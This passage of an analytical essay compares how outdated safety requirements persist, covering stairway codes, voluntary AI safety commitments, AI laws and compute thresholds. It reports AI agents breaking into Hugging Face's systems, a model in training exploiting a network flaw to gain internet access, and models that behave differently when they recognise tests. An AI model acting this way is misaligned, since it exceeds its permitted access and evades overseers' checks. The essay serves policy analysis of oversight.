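If the body responsible for a requirement stops defending it, as OSHA did when it called its own chemical limits outdated, that is strong evidence that the requirement has outlived its basis. Continued defense is weaker evidence that the basis still holds, since NIST defended Dual_EC_DRBG for six years after the warning at the Crypto conference.

The International Code Council has partly changed its position on stairways. At hearings in April 2026, its government members voted 86 to 34 to allow a single exit in apartment buildings of up to four storeys, according to its *middle housing updates resources and the road to 2030*. Smith and colleagues had asked for six storeys. Preliminary results of the online vote that followed also favoured the change. OBOA, the association of Oregon's building officials, lists conditions that include a maximum of four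 apartments per floor, a limit on each floor's area and automatic smoke detection.

Several states have gone further than the council. Seven passed laws in 2025 to allow or study single-stairway buildings. Colorado required some cities to allow them up to five storeys by December 2027, and Texas let its cities allow up to six. Idaho passed a similar law in 2026 for up to six storeys. But Connecticut repealed its 2024 law, which would have allowed up to four storeys, before it took effect. Fire officials had objected, and Commercial Record's *Single-Stair Code Repeal Deals Blow to Missing Middle Housing, Advocates Say* (2026) reports that legislators had earlier considered tying the change to extra fire department staff and equipment.

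These votes mostly show how legislators weigh housing costs against firefighters' objections. They are weak evidence about the risk because no state had better data on deaths than Pew's.

One way to sort the arguments about a requirement is to ask whether a measurement could prove them wrong. Researchers can test the claim that firefighters on the stairs slow down an evacuation by timing it. The claim that codes have required two stairways for decades may be true, but no measurement from a fire could show that it is a bad reason to keep the rule. The same test applies to reformers' arguments. Cheaper housing and brighter apartments are good reasons to change a rule, but they don't show that its technical basis has failed.

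Non-technical defences can be reasonable. For example, the cost of replacing old devices was a good reason to keep SHA-1 for a while. But defenders who talk only about the cost of changing have in effect conceded that the technical basis has failed, and are arguing only about when to change.

Defences that appear late also deserve a closer look. Opponents of single stairways now mention active shooters and medical emergencies, but Pew's researchers found nobody who had argued for a second stairway on medical grounds before the recent proposals. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the medical argument is wrong. A second stairway might help paramedics, and someone should find out how often.

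### Would a committee adopt it today?

A useful test is whether the evidence for an old requirement would satisfy the procedure that now applies to new ones. This test sets aside the cost of changing, which is often the main argument for keeping an old rule. Most of OSHA's 1971 exposure limits would probably fail, because OSHA took them from existing lists without making the finding of significant risk that a new limit needs.

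But a committee might well readopt an old rule for poor reasons. England has introduced a requirement for a second staircase in new blocks of flats above 18 metres, starting on 30 September 2026. The government first proposed a threshold of 30 metres and lowered it after fire chiefs and others objected. Part of the case for 18 metres was that it matched the Building Safety Act. Both heights came from old London rules, one about firefighting and the other about daylight.

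The same number can therefore pass this check because officials already use it elsewhere. For the American rule, the answer depends on the building's height. Two American code-writing bodies now support single stairways up to four storeys, which the National Fire Protection Association's codes already allowed. For five and six storeys, a careful committee could decide either way on the present evidence.

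### Reviews, sunset clauses and clutter

Standards bodies already review old requirements on a schedule. ASTM committees, for example, review every standard at least once every five years and then revise, reapprove or withdraw it. The furnace curve has survived every review since 1970, when ASTM published Harmathy and Lie's criticism of it. A committee can reapprove a standard without any new evidence that it works, so a high reapproval rate may mean that the standards are good or that nobody looked closely.

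Reviews also tend to favour the existing text. NFSA (2026), a voting guide from the sprinkler industry's association, describes a proposal at the April hearings that would have required sprinklers when owners rebuild certain fire-damaged buildings. The vote was 46 to 46, one short of a majority, so the proposal failed at that stage. Keeping the existing text after a tie blocks bad new rules as well as good ones, but it also lets an old rule survive when half the voters want to change it.

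Some states are now reviewing their codes less often. Model building codes usually change every three years, but Connecticut will leave six years between its next updates, and California has frozen most changes to its residential code until June 2031. Housing groups support these delays because new requirements add costs, but the delays also postpone the removal of old requirements, including the one for a second stairway, unless legislators intervene.

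A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Most Australian federal regulations expire this way after about ten years. After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest wanted NIST's standards to have sunset clauses too.

Sunset clauses work badly when too many rules expire together. In 2022 the British government proposed that most laws inherited from the European Union should lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. Officials first had to find thousands of these laws, and critics warned that useful protections would disappear by accident. In May 2023 the government dropped the general expiry and instead listed about 600 laws to revoke. If officials have only a few hours for each rule, they will probably renew nearly everything or let some good rules lapse.

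Governments can also order agencies to review their own rules. A 1980 law gives American agencies ten years to review each new rule that significantly affects many small businesses. These reviews can uncover costs that nobody predicted, but an agency has little to gain from finding that its own rule never worked. Even when an agency knows a rule is flawed, it may be unable to change it quickly. OSHA has known for decades that its exposure limits are too weak, and another review would not give it the power to change them faster.

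Companies also build up unnecessary rules of their own. In 2018 Drew Rae and other safety researchers in Australia used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, paperwork and roles that people maintain in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. They described its three main sources as duplicated work, general rules applied to jobs they don't fit, and instructions with needless detail. Adding a form after an accident is easy and looks responsible, but anyone who removes one takes the same personal risk as someone who drops password expiry.

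Asking workers is a good way to find clutter, because they know which forms nobody reads, but their experience is a poor guide to precautions against rare disasters. A worker may check a gas alarm every week for 30 years without ever needing it, and would be wrong to conclude that it was useless.

### False alarms

Any of these methods can lead a reviewer to reject a sound requirement. G. K. Chesterton wrote in 1929 that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why it is there before removing it. This is good advice, but following it without exception would mean keeping the temperatures Woolson's committee chose forever, because nobody can discover why it chose them.

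A requirement may also serve a useful purpose that nobody recorded. New York required a second way out because wooden stairs burn. Firefighters later came to rely on the second stairway for their hoses, and they would still need it for that if every staircase were concrete. Anyone who read only the requirement's history would miss this use. A reviewer can find such uses by asking the people who rely on the requirement, including those who oppose changing it.

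Safety margins are easy to mistake for waste because they are rarely needed. In the Minnesota model, the second stairway matters only if the sprinklers fail and two doors are open. Sprinklers fail in about 12% of fires. If each door were open in a quarter of those cases, which is only a guess, the second stairway would matter in 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.75% of fires, or about one in 133. A city could have 100 fires in these buildings without anyone needing it. Both good and useless backups normally go unneeded for that long, so lack of use doesn't show which kind a backup is.

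The critics of a requirement can have interests too. Stephen Smith, who helped write the six-storey proposal, also worked on Pew's study, and the proposal opens with a photograph of one proponent's single-stairway condo building. The sprinkler association recommended voting for the four-storey change, which makes sprinklers more important. The home builders' association's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (NAHB, 2026) notes that association members sat on most of the committees that develop the code. On the other side, the firefighters' union argues that single-stairway buildings need larger crews. Although these interests don't make anyone's evidence wrong, they are a reason to check the calculations, especially when anyone can do so from the published figures, as with Pew's interval.

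How much evidence we should demand before relaxing a requirement depends partly on how easily we could reverse a mistake. A college that drops password expiry can bring it back the next day. An apartment building may stand for a century, and adding a second stairway later would be very expensive. If single-stairway buildings turned out to be dangerous, changing the code back would not protect the people already living in them. It is therefore sensible to allow single-stairway buildings only up to four storeys at first, require sprinklers and self-closing doors, and keep a register so that researchers can identify the buildings.

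But waiting can also lead to deaths. Pew argues that expensive rules keep people in older buildings, where fires are deadlier. On Rodnyansky's figures, even if a single stairway tripled the death rate in new apartments, from 1.2 to 3.6 per million, that rate would still be less than half the rate in older ones. Part of that gap may come from differences between the residents, who are probably richer in new buildings. The safety gain is also limited to people who would otherwise have stayed in an older building, and doesn't extend to those who would have moved into a new one with two stairways.

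## What has happened to voluntary AI safety commitments since 2023

Changing a building code takes years of proposals and votes, but an AI developer can change a voluntary safety commitment by posting a new document on its website. The main developers have made many such commitments since 2023 and have already rewritten or dropped several. So far, they seem to have abandoned commitments that still made sense more often than they have kept outdated ones.

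### Who wrote the commitments and who checks them

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to voluntary safety commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Nine more companies signed later.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks that set out the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

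Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it called "a living document". Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. The promises in these frameworks are mostly conditional. Under OpenAI's current version, a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

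The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

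| Commitment | Who wrote it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Officials and company executives | The companies themselves | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Governments and companies | The companies themselves | No penalty |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Each developer | The developer's staff and board, sometimes with outside reviewers | The developer decides |
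| White House accord, 2026 | The White House and six companies | An outside evaluator that works with the company | The company's board must see that it fixes the problem |

At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. A developer that breaks its own safety framework mainly risks its reputation, although some laws now refer to these frameworks. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document about its legal duties.

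### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledges. They turned the pledges into a detailed list of actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

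These scores measure what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company that protects its model weights well but keeps the details secret, which may be sensible, gets no credit for that protection.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including American regulation of medical devices and the UK's AI Security Institute. It rated each one on the same six questions, such as whether an outside body can impose consequences and whether the people affected can challenge decisions, using four ratings from "strong" to "failing". Voluntary commitments were rated failing on four of the six questions, the worst result of all. The AI Security Institute was rated failing on one, because it cannot force a developer to do anything, and medical device regulation on none.

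Rost was the only rater and acknowledges that another analyst could judge borderline cases differently. The finding that no outsider verified what the developers reported is also partly out of date, because evaluators have since started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

Neither study was designed to assess whether each commitment was still worth keeping, so a company could get a perfect score for keeping a promise that no longer protects anyone. To judge a change, we need to know what the developer changed and why. The table lists the main changes and classifies their causes. The classification is partly a matter of judgement because developers usually give several reasons.

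| Date | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework | Evidence, by its own account |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival has weaker safeguards | Competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic revises its policy, and critics say it is weaker | Unclear |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to its framework | Evidence |
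| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Competition and politics |
| August 2026 | OpenAI extends its monitoring and pauses some training | Incident |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise outside evaluators employee-like access | Incident |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Politics |
| November 2026 | OpenAI starts its evaluator programme with narrower access | Probably competition |

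### OpenAI and Google disagree about persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covered the risk that a model could become dangerously good at changing people's minds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved this risk to other policies, such as OpenAI's ban on using its products for political campaigning. OpenAI explained that it now tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm was either immediate or impossible to undo.

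Persuasion arguably fails the last test, since its effects on public opinion would probably build up slowly. That may justify leaving it out of the framework, but OpenAI did not show that persuasive models were harmless. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion. Under the first version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, so a rise of one level could have delayed a product. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from removing the category, though this doesn't prove that was its reason.

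Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision dealt mainly with security and with models that might deceive their developers. In September, with much the same evidence as OpenAI, the company added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks. Evidence alone therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular task). He said OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad it had updated the framework (Fortune, 2025). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearly better, partly because it covers the risk that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could cause harm inside the company. But it describes the safeguards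 as so vaguely specified that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. These conditions are useful restraints, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

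### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026. Its original policy was to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Under version 3.0 of the policy, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* in The Indian Express, Anthropic will not halt a model it considers dangerous if a competitor has already released one that is as good or better.

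Anthropic gave a technical reason and a competitive one for scaling back its safety policy. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that some models had come close to the policy's capability thresholds, but tests could not establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither prove a high risk nor rule it out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also argued that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development. The company added that the American government now cared more about competitiveness than regulation, so a federal law binding all developers was unlikely.

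The technical reason shows the thresholds were hard to use, but it doesn't justify dropping the pledge. If a test can't rule out a danger, a cautious developer can act as though the danger is real. OpenAI did this six months later, when it restricted work on a model it couldn't show was below its own highest threshold.

Kaplan's competitive argument is stronger. Like a website owner who gave up SHA-1 early, a company that pauses alone takes on all of the disadvantage, while most of the benefit depends on what others do. Pausing may make things worse if the companies that overtake it are less careful. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage. The basic reasoning, that developers should have safeguards ready before they build something dangerous, was as sound in 2026 as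 in 2023.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the company with announcing the change openly but thinks the change will make future agreements between developers and governments harder. In a second post, he describes the result as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change within Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and that flexible goals work better.

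In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, with some outside review, and a public roadmap of safety goals. The roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February the company set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. The company says it met the goal in October, almost three months early, and moved it to an archive that keeps the original wording. This is a good way to end a commitment, because anyone can see what the company promised and why the promise no longer applies. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

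Anthropic has also kept adjusting its thresholds. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons.

### An attack changes OpenAI's safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

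OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had been too narrow. It had focused on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training and testing in which models could use tools. It now monitors all such training and testing for its more capable models, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself.

At about the same time, OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, an upcoming model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra's early test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. In this case the threshold worked as intended, since OpenAI kept its commitment without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, even though this meant pausing some of its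 own work.

But Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Another unreleased model carried it out, before OpenAI had said that any model might be Critical. The framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, so the attack showed that OpenAI had assumed too much about the safety of less capable ones. OpenAI accepted that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework.

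The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's view that the changes were not solely a response to the attack. That is probably true, since the results for Astra would have required some of the changes anyway. But OpenAI stopped several kinds of work immediately after the attack, so the attack is the best explanation for the timing.

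The new safeguards soon failed too. On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in the network's settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access and to require a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also concluded that it should not rely on "sandboxing alone", meaning isolated environments intended to contain a model. It had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

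OpenAI took about five weeks to publicly acknowledge that its safeguards were inadequate, while NIST took six years with Dual_EC_DRBG. OpenAI did not need a committee's approval, and after a real attack it could hardly claim the danger was theoretical. California has since sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the attack among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

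### Testing before release is no longer enough

The attack also weakened the technical basis of the 2023 White House pledge to test models before release. Testing at that point makes sense if the main danger is what the public might do with a model, so outside evaluators have usually tested the finished model shortly before launch. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

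Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example whether its monitoring covers every use. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently during them. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it sells evaluations and wanted more access, but the July attack supports it. Testing just before release can still catch a model that would help a member of the public build a weapon, but we can't learn much from it about what models do inside the company before release.

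### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, received company computers, desks and access to internal systems under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly object if it does. Anthropic's other evaluators have more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, which is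 reviewing Anthropic's biological and chemical risk assessment, needs permission to publish.

OpenAI's programme, announced a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more restricted. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff they may speak to. METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it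 won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and Apollo has the right to explain publicly what it could not see. That right may matter most, because readers will at least know how much weight to give Apollo's reports.

OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it plausibly does, but that it falls short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention. If so, the accord made it easier to retreat from the pledge. Its signatories never specified how much access an evaluator should have, so OpenAI could fulfil it without keeping Altman's stronger pledge. The limits were probably meant to protect trade secrets. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted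 significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks.

Better access would not solve everything. METR staff and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to review in that time that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

### New promises with weak measurements

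In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for laws on risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators and the speed of AI development. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. One may be its decision to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which Anthropic said was unrelated to any security incident. Anthropic still slows down sometimes, but it has dropped its promise to pause, so outsiders can no longer hold it to a published rule about when.

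Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to define these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI also wants the limits to be adjustable and to use other tests, which would help, but a standard that relied heavily on perplexity would have a doubtful technical basis from the start.

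### How quickly can developers retire a bad test?

AI developers have already had to give up one popular test, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024 to measure how well models fix faults in real software. Developers use results from such tests to judge how capable a model is, and safety frameworks depend on those judgements, although the tests are not themselves safety commitments.

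On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that the test no longer measured coding ability well. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. Some models had also seen some of the test's problems during training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation before the end of the year.

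So a developer can abandon a bad test almost as soon as it finds the fault, and can abandon the replacement if that is bad too, but it cannot make others follow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks test results, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on 3 September, more than six months after OpenAI's announcement. Old scores are a kind of installed base, because a company that switches tests can no longer compare its new model directly with earlier ones, but rerunning a few models on a new test costs far less than replacing fire doors.

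### Kept or dropped, sound or unsound

The table sorts the clearest examples by whether the technical basis still holds and whether the developer kept the commitment or practice.

| | Kept | Dropped or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis mostly holds** | OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | Anthropic's pause pledge; OpenAI's testing of fine-tuned models; Altman's pledge of employee-like access |
| **Basis has failed or weakened** | Testing before release as the main outside check, until late 2026 | OpenAI's reliance on sandboxing; its use of SWE-bench Verified |

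OpenAI's decision on persuasion is missing because it is unclear which row it belongs in. Anthropic would probably object to where its pause pledge is placed, since it believes pausing alone would not have made anyone safer.

People lose a working protection when a developer drops a sound commitment. They would lose little if it dropped an unsound one, but they may trust that commitment too much while it remains, as buyers of certified products trusted Dual_EC_DRBG. The remedies for these two problems conflict. An expiry date helps remove unsound commitments, but it also gives a developer a convenient moment to let a sound one lapse. Making a commitment legally binding protects it from competitive pressure, but also makes it harder to correct if its basis fails.

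In this small sample, developers dropped or narrowed three sound commitments and kept one practice whose basis had weakened, though they are now supplementing it. This happened because developers can change their own frameworks without approval from an inspector or court, and rivals and investors give them reasons to do so.

The count may exaggerate the difference, because journalists report a broken promise at once, while a useless one may go unnoticed for years. Three years is also a short time for a commitment to become outdated. California's furniture test was eight years old when Babrauskas's experiments cast doubt on it.

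## AI safety requirements that are becoming hard to remove

AI developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks in a day. But legislators have begun to put parts of those frameworks into law, and auditors and insurers have begun to ask for them. Similar backing from laws, auditors and insurers kept several older requirements in use after their technical basis failed.

Most AI requirements are too new to be outdated. Compute thresholds, which limit a law to models trained with more than a certain number of calculations, are the most likely to become outdated first. Their technical basis is weakening at a rate we can roughly estimate.

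### Laws built on the developers' own practices

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, so they need staff to write it. The Legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily.

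California's SB 53 requires developers to have a framework but lets them decide what goes in it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they only have to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. They can change the framework at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework is therefore now much harder to remove than any promise in it, and SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge.

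The penalties are small. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 figure. Each state that copies the figure gives California another reason to keep it, because developers would complain about having to follow different definitions.

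In Europe, the AI Act already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which the European Commission has accepted as adequate. Anthropic has signed it, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. A developer that chooses another method has to persuade the Commission that it works, so most will probably follow the code even when they know a better method.

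Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to match a particular law, are meant to replace the code. Other work already depends on the code. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI office agents with 157 scenarios, sorted partly by the code's risk categories. Rewriting such a test would take little work, but much more would depend on a harmonised standard.

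Some of what developers now offer voluntarily is also close to existing law. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators and permission for rivals to coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this had become law in Europe in August 2025.

### Standards, certificates and auditors

The AI Act also has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as credit scoring. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the harmonised standards setting out how to comply were not ready. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* gives this as one reason the EU amended the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

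The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, which is very fast for European law. This shows that the EU can change AI rules quickly when companies and regulators both want it to. But the EU changed the dates much more than the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act regulates too much, but her point should also worry people who disagree, because a later date is easier to agree on than a better rule. Companies will spend the extra time preparing for the current rules, so an installed base will exist before the duties begin.

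ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It covers things like policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, but does not specify how safe a model has to be. Outside auditors certify companies against the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to refute because it covers a management process. An experiment could show that a flame test doesn't predict how a sofa burns, but it is much less clear what result would show that a management process doesn't work. Certificates also have other uses. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use international standards, and Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) matched several duties in a draft of the law to ISO/IEC 42001. Customers who can't judge a model can ask for the certificate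 instead. If the standard stopped helping, it would probably persist much as password expiry has, because auditors can check it easily and nobody gets into trouble for having it.

Mandatory audits have been slower to arrive. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. A draft of SB 53 also required yearly audits, but delayed them until 2030 to give what another Assembly analysis calls a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Illinois has adopted an audit requirement that begins in 2028.

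Once audits are required, an industry makes money from them and has a reason to defend the requirement, as flame retardant makers defended California's furniture test. Under the draft of SB 53, auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so an auditor could truthfully report compliance with a protocol that no longer protected anyone. Auditors who had to check whether the protocols worked would be more likely to expose an outdated one, though they would need much better access and much more time.

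### Insurers could go either way

Insurers play a large part in fire and electrical safety. In 1894, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers do something similar for AI agents. Most of the risk from agents currently falls under ordinary policies whose premiums don't account for it, and some insurers have started to exclude it. The report proposes that insurers treat an audit against a recognised standard as a sign of lower risk, and possibly as a minimum condition for cover. It also suggests that governments recognise effective private standards in their purchasing rules. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the proposal, though his co-authors include people at universities, insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

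If insurers adopted these proposals, a company that dropped an outdated safeguard might lose its insurance, which would deter it much more than a $1 million fine. Government purchasing rules could have the same effect on any developer that wants public contracts.

Unlike auditors, insurers pay when a safeguard fails, so they should want to replace a useless one. This works well for common losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, because insurers soon see which customers make claims, but badly for rare disasters, where they would have too few cases, as Pew did with stairways. Trout and colleagues also warn that AI changes too fast for loss records to keep up, since the length of task an agent can complete is doubling roughly every four months. They want insurers to use performance tests instead, but those can also go out of date.

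### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

To train a language model, a developer feeds it text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give a simple formula for the number of operations:

C = 6 × N × D

Training a model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the estimate is close enough for a legal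 threshold.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The EU probably chose this threshold to capture models as capable as the best at the time of drafting. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a figure quoted in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

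The American figure of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report larger training runs to the government. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the order as revoked, but California and New York still use the figure, much as the 18-metre rule still reflects an old London limit on firefighting. By Epoch's estimate, even GPT-5 took only 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so it would fall below California's threshold.

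Neither figure marks a known point at which models become dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of the proposals would have governments ban any model trained with more than a set number of operations, and that limit ranges from 10^24 to 10^27. Experts who disagree by a factor of a thousand are mostly relying on judgement. A threshold can still be useful, but nobody should defend a particular number as a scientific finding.

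### How fast a threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that originally needed 10^25.

| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
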